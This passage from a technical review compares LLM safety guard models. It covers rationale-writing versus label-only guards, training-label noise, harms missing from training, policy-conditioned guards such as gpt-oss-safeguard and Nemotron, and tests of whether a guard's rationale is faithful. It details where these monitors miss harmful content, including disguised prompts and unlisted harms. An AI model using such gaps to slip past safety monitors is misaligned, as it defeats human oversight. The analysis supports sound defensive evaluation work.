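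The reasoning guards Na tested had 1 and 3 billion parameters, and all followed GuardReasoner's training recipe. Larger models might make better use of a rationale, and the REALGUARD controls at 8B don't settle whether they do. Na did not test guards that use tools or models that learn to reason by trial and error instead of copying GPT-4o, and leaves images and languages other than English to later work. The finding that resampling the rationale rarely changes the verdict also comes only from guards trained with GuardReasoner's recipe.

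### Errors in the training labels

Na also tested how well LeanGuard tolerates mistakes in its training data, by corrupting a share of the labels at random before training.

| Share of training labels corrupted | LeanGuard F1 | T5-base F1, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard loses about 0.8 points for every 10% of its training labels that are corrupted. With 10% corrupted, it still matches GuardReasoner-1B trained on clean labels, which matters to developers who have to rely on cheap or hurried annotation.

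Na presents this as evidence against the belief that a heavier reasoning guard is more robust, but both models in the test return only labels. Na's argument that a reasoning guard would do no better is theoretical. It holds that a guard that seldom revises its initial verdict would repeat the learned errors in its final answer. This may well be right, and GPT-4o tends to justify whatever label it receives, which is another reason to doubt that a reasoning guard would do better. Settling the question would require training a reasoning guard on the same corrupted labels.

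Random errors also do less harm than real ones because they tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas annotators who misread the rules in the same way bias the guard in one direction. The test measures only robustness to errors in the training labels. An attacker who disguises a request doesn't change those labels, so LeanGuard's tolerance of bad labels is not evidence that it would resist such an attack.

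## Testing a guard on kinds of harm it was not trained on

Every guard eventually receives messages containing a kind of harm that was not in its training data. If the operator already knows about the harm, a written rule may be enough for a policy-conditioned guard. Until someone writes that rule, the guard can rely only on its training. It has to flag the message as unsafe and, as a separate task, name what is wrong with it.

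A binary guard can only flag a message. A guard with a closed list must also assign each message it flags to an existing category. Only a guard with open categories can label a harm that isn't on the list.

*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a harm that a guard fails to flag. A user mentions an abandoned lodge at a ski resort and asks how to move in without paying rent or being noticed. ShieldGemma-9B, which was trained on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, passes the request as safe. A guard that answered "trespassing" would have blocked the request and sent it to the right team. One that answered "violent crime" would also have blocked it, but would have sent it to the wrong team, where a reviewer could correct the label.

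### The evidence that open categories generalize better

Liu and colleagues claim that GuardReasoner can recognize "open-ended categories" of harm. Their evidence is a single illustrated case in which it does better than Llama Guard 3. The case comes from WildGuardTest, and the matching training set supplies 68% of GuardReasoner's training examples.

Liu and colleagues did not remove any category from training to test the guard on it. Their benchmarks also score only the binary labels, so a guard that named every harm incorrectly would get the same F1 as one that named them all correctly.

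Zheng and colleagues make a similar claim for RSafe, a guard that reasons before giving a verdict and learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct label. They kept WildGuardTest out of the training data and describe the results on it as a test of emerging harm categories. But RSafe's training prompt listed 18 categories from widely used benchmarks, and the team did not remove any that overlapped with the test.

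RSafe's F1 was 0.772, the same as an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard's. It did better on adversarial prompts (0.668 against 0.609) and worse on ordinary ones (0.845 against 0.872), so its strength seems to be detecting harm in disguised wording. Its score rose to 0.823 only when the team gave it the test's own list of harms, which tests a different ability.

*ProGuard* (2025) comes closest to measuring open categories. For each benchmark, its developers removed a random half of the categories from the list. They then scored separately whether a guard could tell that an unsafe item fell outside the remaining list and whether it could propose a plausible category for it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to force such items into the remaining categories. The 7-billion-parameter ProGuard was much better at spotting unlisted harms, and the 3-billion version roughly matched the closed models.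 Most models did poorly, and ProGuard's developers describe the task as highly challenging.

This is evidence that training can improve a guard's ability to recognize harms missing from its list. It doesn't show that open categories help a guard catch more harm, because the test uses only items already known to be unsafe. Shortening the list is also different from removing examples of a harm from the training data. A plausible category name can still be wrong or too broad to be useful.

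### Removing four topics from the training data

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports a held-out test of flagging. Its guard, LEG, is an encoder with two outputs. One labels the whole prompt safe or unsafe, and the other does the same for each word. The words labeled unsafe serve as the explanation, in place of written prose. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the training labels mark "hack" and "steal personal data" as unsafe.

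The University of Arizona researchers who built LEG obtained the word labels from GPT-4o-mini. They asked it why each training prompt was safe, then why the same prompt was unsafe. They kept only the words that appeared in both answers, and only when both answers agreed with the correct verdict. This method produced word labels for two thirds of the prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset for the held-out test. It is a stricter filter than GuardReasoner's, where GPT-4o justified whatever label it received.

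Each unsafe prompt in WildGuardMix has a topic. The researchers chose four topics at random, deleted every training example on those topics, and trained the guard again. They compared this guard with one trained on all the examples.

| Topic removed | F1, full training | F1, topic removed | Word-marking F1, full | Word-marking F1, removed | Harmful prompts caught (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
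| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 40.4 | 24, then 14, of 31 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 43, then 43, of 44 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 76.8 | 74.1 | 49, then 48, of 60 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 39, then 40, of 40 |

The last column is an inference from the F1 scores. Only unsafe prompts have topics, so each topic's test set probably contains no harmless prompts and the guard can't produce a false positive. Precision is then 100%, and recall follows directly:

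recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

For copyright, that is 0.622 / 1.378, or about 45%. The paper's discussion calls the 62.2% figure "accuracy", which makes the result sound better than it is. Without copyright examples in training, the guard apparently missed more than half of the copyright requests. On the other three topics, the number of prompts it caught changed by at most one.

Performance on those three topics may have held up because related examples remained in the training data. The researchers removed four topics from WildGuardMix but kept a separate one for misinformation that causes material harm. Cyberattack prompts probably share some wording and intent with fraud prompts. No other topic on the list is closely related to copyright.

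Vocabulary may matter too, since a request for the full text of a novel can consist entirely of ordinary words, whereas requests about violence often contain alarming ones. Even with full training, LEG was worse at marking words on copyright than on any other topic. The researchers conclude that LEG learned general signs of unsafe intent instead of memorizing words specific to each topic. Three of the rows fit that conclusion, but the copyright result suggests that the general signs don't cover everything.

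The lack of harmless prompts also limits what the high scores can show, since a guard that flagged everything would score 100 in every row. LEG seems unlikely to do that, because a version of the same size trained on all of WildGuardMix flagged only 5.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words. But the researchers don't report that figure for the version trained without the four topics.

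### Why another dataset is not another harm

Many papers describe a guard as generalizing "out of domain" when it does well on a dataset it wasn't trained on. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) tests its 8-billion-parameter guard, ARBITER, this way. ARBITER writes a short argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe, compares them, and then gives its label and the phrases that count as evidence.

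The team trained separate versions on AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, and tested each version on the other two datasets. Among guards trained on the same data, ARBITER had the highest F1 in five of the six pairings. This result matters to operators whose users write differently from the people in the training data.

It provides much less evidence about new harms. AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, for example, both cover violence, hate, sexual content and privacy. Some of their prompts are also nearly the same. The LEG researchers found that 10.2% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts had a word overlap of at least 90% with a WildGuardMix training prompt.

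ARBITER's error rates show how misleading a drop in F1 can be.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 88.9 | 6.2% | 13.7% |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.9 | 38.5% | 7.8% |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 68.8 | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 82.2 | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 80.1 | 12.6% | 26.1% |
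| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 73.9 | 6.7% | 36.3% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix loses 20 points of F1 when tested on ToxicChat, even though both of its error rates fall slightly. The score drops because fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful, and F1 falls when harmful items are rare, even if the guard recognizes harm just as well.

On AEGIS2.0, the same version misses fewer harmful prompts than it does on its own dataset, but it flags 38.5% of the harmless ones. A guard that failed to recognize new harms would miss more harmful prompts and flag fewer harmless ones. The annotators of the two datasets probably had different thresholds for calling a prompt harmful.

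The ToxicChat version has a high miss rate on WildGuardMix, at 36.3%. Unfamiliar harms or WildGuardMix's adversarial phrasing could be the cause. Separating these explanations would require results by category and a record of which categories the training data contained.

ARBITER's results also don't settle whether the reasoning helped. Islam and colleagues trained the same base model to give its label and evidence phrases without reasoning. ARBITER beat this version by 0.2 to 6.3 points in five of the six cross-dataset pairings and did worse by 3.2 points in the sixth. However, ARBITER was also trained with an added loss that stops the long reasoning text from outweighing the label.

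With the ordinary loss, the two-sided reasoning did worse than no reasoning in five of the six pairings. The team didn't try the special loss without reasoning, so the advantage could come from the loss, the reasoning or the combination.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-GUARD, a successor to ARBITER that learns from it but does its intermediate reasoning in internal states. LR-GUARD beat ARBITER in four of the six cross-dataset pairings, which suggests that the guard doesn't need to write its reasoning out.

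### Uneven coverage and silent misses

An average score across categories can hide large differences between them. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on a benchmark built from more than 150 published safety policies. On the categories drawn from Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

Kang and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of harmful and harmless items, so about half of it is harmful. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667, and the average for hate speech is only slightly higher. The F1 of 0.273 for identity misrepresentation implies that most guards miss most cases. At a precision of 0.70, for example, it corresponds to a recall of about 17%.

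A likely explanation is that developers trained their guards on plenty of hate speech and little impersonation. Llama Guard's scores across versions fit this. Between the first and fourth versions, its F1 on Instagram's misinformation rules rose from 0.045 to 0.692. Its F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

But these aren't held-out tests, because nobody controlled what each guard had trained on. A guard may also score low because its rules differ from the test's. Llama Guard 3's list has no category for identity misrepresentation, so "safe" could be the correct answer under its own policy.

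The guards' errors are mostly failures to flag harmful content. On the social media rules, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479, so the guards let through about half of the harmful items. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) examined missed items in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They used 5,761 harmful prompts in seven categories to test Llama Guard 3 and several small models trained on its labels. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed 1,520 of the prompts, or 26%.

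Every model labeled most of its misses "safe" instead of placing them in a neighboring category. The models did this most often with hate and defamation, followed by illicit acts such as fraud. All seven categories were in the small models' training data, so the study doesn't test new harms directly. Still, if guards label familiar harms "safe", they probably do the same with unfamiliar ones.

An operator looking for new harms can review flagged messages with odd labels to find those that the guard caught but put in the wrong category, as the closed models did in ProGuard's test. To find harmful messages that the guard missed, a human has to read a sample of the traffic it marked safe.

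### A procedure for a held-out test

None of these studies compares a label-only guard with a rationale-first guard on a harm that neither was trained on. The following test would do that, using copyright infringement as the example.

1. Remove the category and its near relatives from the training data. For copyright, that includes software piracy and counterfeit goods. Search the text as well as the labels, because a prompt filed under fraud may still be about piracy, and a rationale may mention copyright even if the label doesn't. Delete near-copies of the test prompts too.
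2. Train both guards on the reduced data, using the same base model. Train another pair on data with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, so that the smaller training set can't explain a drop.
3. Pair each harmful test prompt with a harmless twin on the same subject. "Give me the complete text of this new novel" might go with "Summarize the plot of this new novel". Kang and colleagues generated their twins with a language model, which they told to keep the topic but make the request comply with the rule. A person should check that each twin really is harmless.
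4. Set each guard's threshold using familiar harms and leave it alone. An operator can't tune a threshold on a harm that nobody has noticed yet.
5. Score flagging by recall on the harmful prompts and the false-positive rate on their twins. Score naming separately.

The base model's general training will have included text about copyright, and no guard developer can undo that. The test therefore measures how the guard performs on a harm that is new to its safety training, which a developer can control.

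#### Scoring the names

Scoring open names requires a list of accepted answers, because "piracy", "copyright infringement" and "unlicensed copying" should all count as correct. *Aegis2.0* (2025) is a useful model. To score a guard with one set of categories on a benchmark with another, it accepts more than one answer for most of the benchmark's categories. For example, an item that OpenAI's benchmark labels as violence can count as violence, criminal planning or illegal weapons.

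The same approach works for open names if people check the matches. Two reviewers who don't know which guard produced a name can sort it as correct, too broad, wrong or missing, and the tester can report how often they agree. "Too broad" needs to be a separate result because a guard that always outputs "illegal activity" is often technically right but gives a reviewer almost no information.

Cruz Filho and colleagues translated several benchmarks into their seven categories and acknowledge that they never measured how well the translated labels match human judgment. They also excluded 441 of the 6,802 test items because their labels had no equivalent. That made sense for a guard with a closed list, but in a test of open categories, items that fit no existing category matter most, so the reference list needs an entry for them.

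The tester should report how often the guard names the kind of harm correctly, both as a share of the prompts it flags and as a share of all harmful prompts. Suppose a guard flags 62 of 100 harmful prompts and names the harm correctly in 40 of those 62. It is then correct on 65% of the prompts it flags, but on only 40% of all the harmful prompts. A guard that flags only the most blatant cases could do very well on the first figure and badly on the second.

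#### How much a small test can show

Held-out tests tend to be small, which makes their results imprecise. For a recall of p measured on n prompts, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a guard catches 62 of 100 prompts, the formula gives 0.62 ± 0.095, or roughly 52% to 72%. Another guard that caught 70 of 100 might be no better. With 400 prompts and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about 57% to 67%. These figures assume the prompts are independent, so a hundred rewordings of five requests would give a much less precise estimate than the formula implies.

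If LEG did catch 14 of 31 copyright prompts, its true recall could be from about 29% to 62% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples better). Both versions were tested on the same prompts and at least ten changed from caught to missed, so the drop from 24 is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

The interval also covers only uncertainty from the choice of prompts. LEG held up on three of four topics, but four topics are far too few to estimate how often a guard will handle a new kind of harm, and adding more copyright prompts wouldn't improve that estimate. A developer with 400 test prompts would probably learn more by spreading them over several unrelated categories than by using them all on one.

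## Adding a new kind of harm by writing a policy

With a policy-conditioned guard, an operator who has spotted a new kind of harm can write a rule describing it and start enforcing that rule the same day. The operator doesn't have to rely on the guard to detect the harm without a rule.

The guard takes the policy as a second input alongside the content:

verdict = f_θ(policy, content)

The policy and the message go into a single prompt, so the guard's processing of the message can depend on the policy's rules. Editing the policy can change the verdict without changing the guard's weights, so the operator doesn't have to retrain it.

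Adding a new kind of harm by writing a policy works only if the guard follows the text. A language model has already learned a general sense of what is harmful, which leads to the same verdict as the policy on most messages. A guard could therefore do well on an ordinary test without using the policy, then fail when someone writes an unusual rule.

### Training a guard to follow the policy

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) train a guard to follow the policy it is given by showing it the same posts many times with different policies. The guard, also called CoPE, is a 9-billion-parameter model from the company Zentropi that reads a policy and a post and outputs a single token, 1 or 0. One hate speech policy might ban even microaggressions, while another bans only violent threats against a few groups, so a mild insult is labelled 1 under the first policy and 0 under the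 second. A guard that ignored the policy would give the same answer both times and be wrong once.

For each of seven harm areas, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions of it. In some areas they then changed individual definitions, for example by removing one group from the protected list, which produced 15 to 25 policies per area.

Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from the French company Mistral, uses a shorter form of policy. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, reduce every rule to a yes/no question, such as "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" The guard's score is

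s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no". The content counts as a violation if s is above 0.5. In training, the same text appears with a question it matches and a question about a neighboring harm that it doesn't match. A text about arson, for instance, is a "yes" for physical violence and might be a "no" for kidnapping.

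These contrasting pairs seem to matter a lot. On a validation set of unfamiliar categories, a version trained only on public safety datasets had an F1 of 61.1%. Adding 4.4 million generated examples raised it to 84.4%. About 62% of the validation set are violations, so a guard that always answered "yes" would have scored about 77%, higher than the version trained only on public data. Training on ordinary safety data therefore taught the model little about following new rules.

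Neither team reports a separate score for completely unfamiliar kinds of harm. Chakrabarti and colleagues held back some policies and posts from training, but their tests cover the same seven areas as the training data. Shieldstral's test categories have different names and boundaries from its training categories, and 2 of the 12 main headings have no counterpart in training. Calvi and colleagues report an F1 of 91.3% for the finished guard, but that score combines those two headings with the 10 more familiar ones. The results are good evidence that a guard can apply a new definition of a familiar harm, but weaker evidence that it can learn a new harm from a description.

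### How gpt-oss-safeguard scores on several policies at once

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The model reasons about the policy before giving its verdict, and the operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In the main test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the model receives several policies with each text, and its answer counts as correct only if it gets the label right under every policy.

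| Model | Correct under all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (not trained as a guard) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (not trained as a guard) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

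A guard that scores 46.3% may be right much more often on each policy, because the score counts only texts where it is right on every policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors under each were independent, a guard that was right 86% of the time on each would be right on all five 47% of the time (0.86⁵). With ten policies, it would need to be right about 93% of the time on each to get a similar score. Real errors probably cluster on difficult texts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

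Training the model to follow policies raised the 120B score by almost 14 points, from 32.5% to 46.3%. Increasing the model's size from 20 to 120 billion parameters added less than 3 points. The versions with and without the policy training can both reason, so the improvement came from the training rather than the ability to reason.

OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it mainly for harms that are new or changing, or that have too few examples to train a classifier. A written policy is therefore a sensible way to start. If the harm turns out to be common, the operator will eventually have enough examples to train a classifier for it.

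OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to the guard by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies for it in March. OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) describes a newer classifier that covers only one harm, images of child sexual abuse.

### Whether reasoning helps with an unfamiliar policy

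Na found that written reasoning made almost no difference on the standard benchmarks, but suggested that it might help with complicated rules. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA tested something close to that in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildGuardMix, with and without rationales. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rationales after seeing the correct labels, much as GPT-4o did for GuardReasoner.

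They then gave the guards new policies from two benchmarks. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and attempts to override a model's instructions. CoSA's policies are written for particular settings, and some allow content a guard would normally block, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script.

| Training of the 8B guard | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Average on new policies |
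|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Both kinds of output, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Both kinds of output, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| One-sentence rationales | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Full rationales | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |

Full rationales beat labels by 3.3 F1 points on the new policies, compared with 0.9 on the standard benchmarks. Nearly all of the 3.3-point gain comes from CoSA, where the policies are most likely to conflict with what the guard learned in training.

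Even with its reasoning turned off, the guard trained on both kinds of output scored a point higher than the label-only guard, so some of the benefit comes from learning from rationales and doesn't depend on writing them. Turning the reasoning on added another 1.3 points. The reasoning guards' scores on CoSA had standard deviations of up to 0.02 across repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

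Having the policy in the prompt can matter much more than reasoning about it. WildGuard, whose prompt has no place for a policy, scored 0.604 on DynaGuardrail, 27 points below the label-only guard whose prompt included the policy. The two have different base models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On CoSA, the gap was only about 6 points, roughly the same as the gain from full rationales.

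Better training data may also substitute for longer reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues added dialogues in which a system instruction lists the allowed and forbidden topics, and the guard decides whether each turn follows it. A guard trained with these dialogues and writing one-sentence rationales scored 0.876 on the new policies, about the same as a guard trained without the dialogues and writing full rationales. Combining full rationales with the extra data raised the score to 0.893. All of these guards write rationales, so the comparison doesn't show how much the dialogues would have helped a guard that returns only labels.

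Shortening or omitting the rationale saves considerable time. On NVIDIA's hardware, the label-only guard took 0.019 seconds per item. One-sentence rationales raised this by 35%, to about 0.026 seconds, and full rationales, which averaged 300 tokens, raised it by 171%, to about 0.051 seconds.

CoPE and Shieldstral show that a guard can follow policies well without writing an explanation. On Chakrabarti and colleagues' own test sets, CoPE beat GPT-4o on hate speech (91% F1 against 87%) and matched it on self-harm (88% each). CoPE probably had an advantage, though, because the labels in its training and test data came from the same process. On Ethos, an outside hate speech benchmark, both models scored 84%. GPT-4o is also a much older general model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how CoPE would do against a guard trained to reason.

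On the new categories in Shieldstral's test, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with its reasoning effort on high, scored 94.1%. Calvi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to reasoning, but gpt-oss-safeguard is also nearly seven times as large and received a full policy prompt for each category. The test also covers only whether a text belongs to a category. Reasoning might help more when a policy has exceptions or one rule that overrides another.

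### One guard with the reasoning on and off

The most useful evidence comes from a guard that can moderate with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes this 4-billion-parameter guard from NVIDIA, which checks text and images in 12 languages. A marker in the prompt can switch on its reasoning, so that it writes a short rationale applying the policy before giving its verdict. With reasoning off, it gives the verdict immediately.

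Singh and colleagues tested both modes on the same two benchmarks of custom policies.

| Policy | F1, reasoning off | F1, reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuardrail: general safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| DynaGuardrail: no financial advice | 0.84 | 0.85 | +0.01 |
| DynaGuardrail: no tax advice | 0.86 | 0.89 | +0.03 |
| DynaGuardrail: prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| CoSA: game | 0.72 | 0.83 | +0.11 |
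| CoSA: public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |
| CoSA: book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 | +0.01 |
| CoSA: language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CoSA: film | 0.86 | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Reasoning raised the score on five policies, lowered it on three and made no difference on one, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Singh and colleagues therefore present the reasoning mode as an aid to audits and policy review, and recommend the direct mode, without reasoning, where speed matters. In direct mode, the guard takes about 33 milliseconds per text under a custom policy.

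Reasoning produced its two largest changes on the game and film policies, raising the score by 11 points on one and lowering it by 13 on the other. Both policies allow things that a guard would normally block, so it is hard to give a simple account of when reasoning helps. Writing a rationale may sometimes lead the guard to apply the exception and sometimes lead it to fall back on its default standard. Some of the change is probably also noise, since scores for individual settings are likely to vary more than the CoSA average.

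The earlier NVIDIA study found a small advantage for reasoning on the same benchmarks, and two differences in training might explain why Nemotron 3.5 shows none. Its developers shortened the rationales it learned from, and in the earlier study most of the advantage disappeared when rationales were short. They also trained it on the dialogues about allowed and forbidden topics, which may have taught the guard to apply unfamiliar rules with or without reasoning. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

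For an operator, the size of the swings matters more than the average of zero. A sensible approach is to label a few hundred messages under the new policy, run the guard in both modes, and keep the faster mode unless reasoning clearly does better. All the scores above are also F1 at a single threshold. The Apple study found that reasoning lowered recall sharply when false alarms had to be rare, and none of these teams reports whether the same happens under a custom policy.

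In Nemotron's prompt format, a custom policy replaces the default list of 24 categories. An operator who wants to add a harm to that list must copy the default categories into the custom policy or run the guard twice. Copying them makes the policy longer, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that each extra policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

### Relabeling past cases or splitting the job in two

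Some rules are easier to show than to state. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, replace the written policy with a library of past decisions. Their system, from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, works as follows:

1. A model extracts the most suspicious phrases from a post, along with its main claim, topic and type of expression.
2. A second model turns this description into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000.
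3. Each case has its own similarity threshold. If the post is similar enough, the case casts one vote for its label.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human.

When the policy changes, moderators update the labels in the library without changing either model. Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, graded at four levels of risk, and set aside 5,000 for the test. A policy revision changed the correct label for a fifth of the 50,000.

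| Average over the four risk levels | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with updated library | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| General model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

CaseLaw's performance hardly declined, but about 8,000 cases in its library had received new labels, if the changes were spread evenly. The fine-tuned model apparently wasn't retrained on them, and the general model had only the policy text. The test shows that relabeled cases work well, but someone has to relabel them first. For a harm nobody has seen before, the library has no cases to retrieve, so an operator would still need a written policy at the start.

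Reviewers can examine the specific cases retrieved from the library, because a vote over those cases decided the label. Each case also includes the reasons for its original decision, but these don't affect the vote.

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), a paper from a team at Meta, presents a system that separates describing content from judging it. In tests on misleading advertisements, one model summarizes the ad and the page it links to, with instructions not to judge them. Another model reads only the summaries and the policy, and decides whether the ad is misleading.

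Splitting the job between two models helped very little by itself. Without training, the two-model system had an F1 of 64.9% on legitimate ads, compared with 64.1% for one model doing the whole job. Training the judging model raised this to 74.2%, slightly below the 75.3% of a single model trained normally. The system reached 79.3% only after three rounds in which the summarizer also learned to write summaries that led the judge to the right answer.

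This approach still requires retraining the judging model for a new policy, but its main advantage is that the training needs no real examples of the new harm. Ahmed and colleagues had a model read legitimate ads and write summaries of imaginary misleading versions. A system trained without real violations scored 78.2%, only a point below the full version. They tested one type of policy on one company's data, so it's unclear whether invented examples would work as well for harms that are harder to imagine.

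### Writing a policy and finding the clause that fails

OpenAI's guide recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and short borderline examples. It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens and advises against words like "generally" and "usually". It also recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Chakrabarti and colleagues use a similar format and avoid any criterion that depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a claim is true or what its writer intended.

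Suppose a chatbot company learns that people are sending bereaved relatives messages written in the voice of the person who died. Nothing on Llama Guard 3's list clearly covers this. The company drafts a short policy:

- **Definition.** "Speaking as the dead" means writing in the first person as a real person whom the conversation describes as dead.
- **V1, violates.** The user asks for a new message that speaks as the dead.
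- **V2, violates.** The user asks for content that could upset a bereaved person.
- **A1, allowed.** The speaker is fictional or died more than 100 years ago.
- **A2, allowed.** The text only repeats words that, according to the conversation, the dead person wrote or said.
- **A3, allowed.** The user is writing in their own voice to or about the dead person.
- **Conflicts.** If an allowed clause applies, the request is allowed.
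- **Human review.** Send the request to a person if it is unclear whether the speaker is dead.
- **Borderline examples.** "Write a text from my late aunt forgiving my cousin" violates V1. "Write a letter from me to my late aunt" is allowed under A3. "Put my late aunt's recipe notes on a card" is allowed under A2.
- **Output.** Give the verdict, the clause and a one-sentence reason.

V2 is the vague clause. Its author wanted to stop people from using the chatbot to torment someone who is grieving, but almost anything about death could upset a bereaved person. The results of a trial might look like this (the outputs are invented for illustration):

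| Request | Intended verdict | Guard's verdict | Guard's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a birthday text to our son from my late wife" | Violates | Violates | V1: a new message in a dead person's voice |
| "What happens during an autopsy?" | Allowed | Violates | V2: the details could upset a bereaved person |
| "What does a cremation cost?" | Allowed | Allowed | No clause applies |
| "List the accounts I should close now that Dad has died" | Allowed | Violates | V2: a reminder of the death could be upsetting |
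| "Write a text telling my brother his wife's death was his fault" | Violates | Allowed | A3: the user is writing in their own voice about a dead person |

With labels alone, the author would see two false alarms and a miss with no obvious connection. The reasons show that both false alarms came from V2 and that the cruel message got through because A3 overrides V2. The author might not have found the override by rereading V2.

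The vague wording also makes the guard inconsistent. It blocks the question about autopsies and allows the one about cremation, although both could upset the same person. Chakrabarti and colleagues similarly warn that a rule against "offensive content about protected groups" leaves a model to fall back on its general sense of what is offensive.

The author can now replace V2 with a narrower rule: "The user asks for a message to a bereaved person that blames them for the death or insults the person who died. This applies even if A3 does." Under this rule, the questions about autopsies and closing accounts are allowed, and the message to the brother is a violation.

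Chakrabarti and colleagues used explanations in a similar way when they wrote CoPE's training policies. They had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, then used a separate moderation tool to label the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, the wording was probably ambiguous. They read those posts and the tool's explanations, revised the policy, and repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They did not measure how much the explanations helped beyond the disagreements alone.

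An author using a guard that returns only labels can still find the faulty clause by deleting one clause at a time and rerunning the failed requests. The autopsy question would pass without V2, and the guard would probably block the message to the brother without A3. With five clauses and three failures, this takes 15 extra runs, or about half a second if Nemotron runs without reasoning.

Deleting a clause and rerunning the guard is useful even when the guard gives reasons, because a guard can cite a clause that had no effect on its verdict. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may describe rules that aren't in the policy. The author can use the stated reason to choose which clause to delete first, and the new verdict shows whether that clause was responsible. The author should then test the revised policy on fresh requests, since the new wording was chosen to fit these five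 requests.

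## Checking whether the explanation reflects the decision

A simple test of whether a guard's rationale is faithful to its decision is to delete a clause the guard cites and run the guard again. Researchers use several such tests, and each needs a different kind of access to the guard.

| Test | What the tester does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Has the guard write its rationale again and compares the verdicts | Repeated runs |
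| Reading internal states | Predicts the verdict from the guard's internal numbers, before or during the writing | The model's weights |
| Early answers | Cuts the rationale short and makes the guard give its verdict at once | Control of the output, ideally with token probabilities |
| Editing | Changes the evidence that the rationale cites and reruns the guard | Ordinary use |
| Label recovery | Asks a judge which verdict the rationale supports | Logs |

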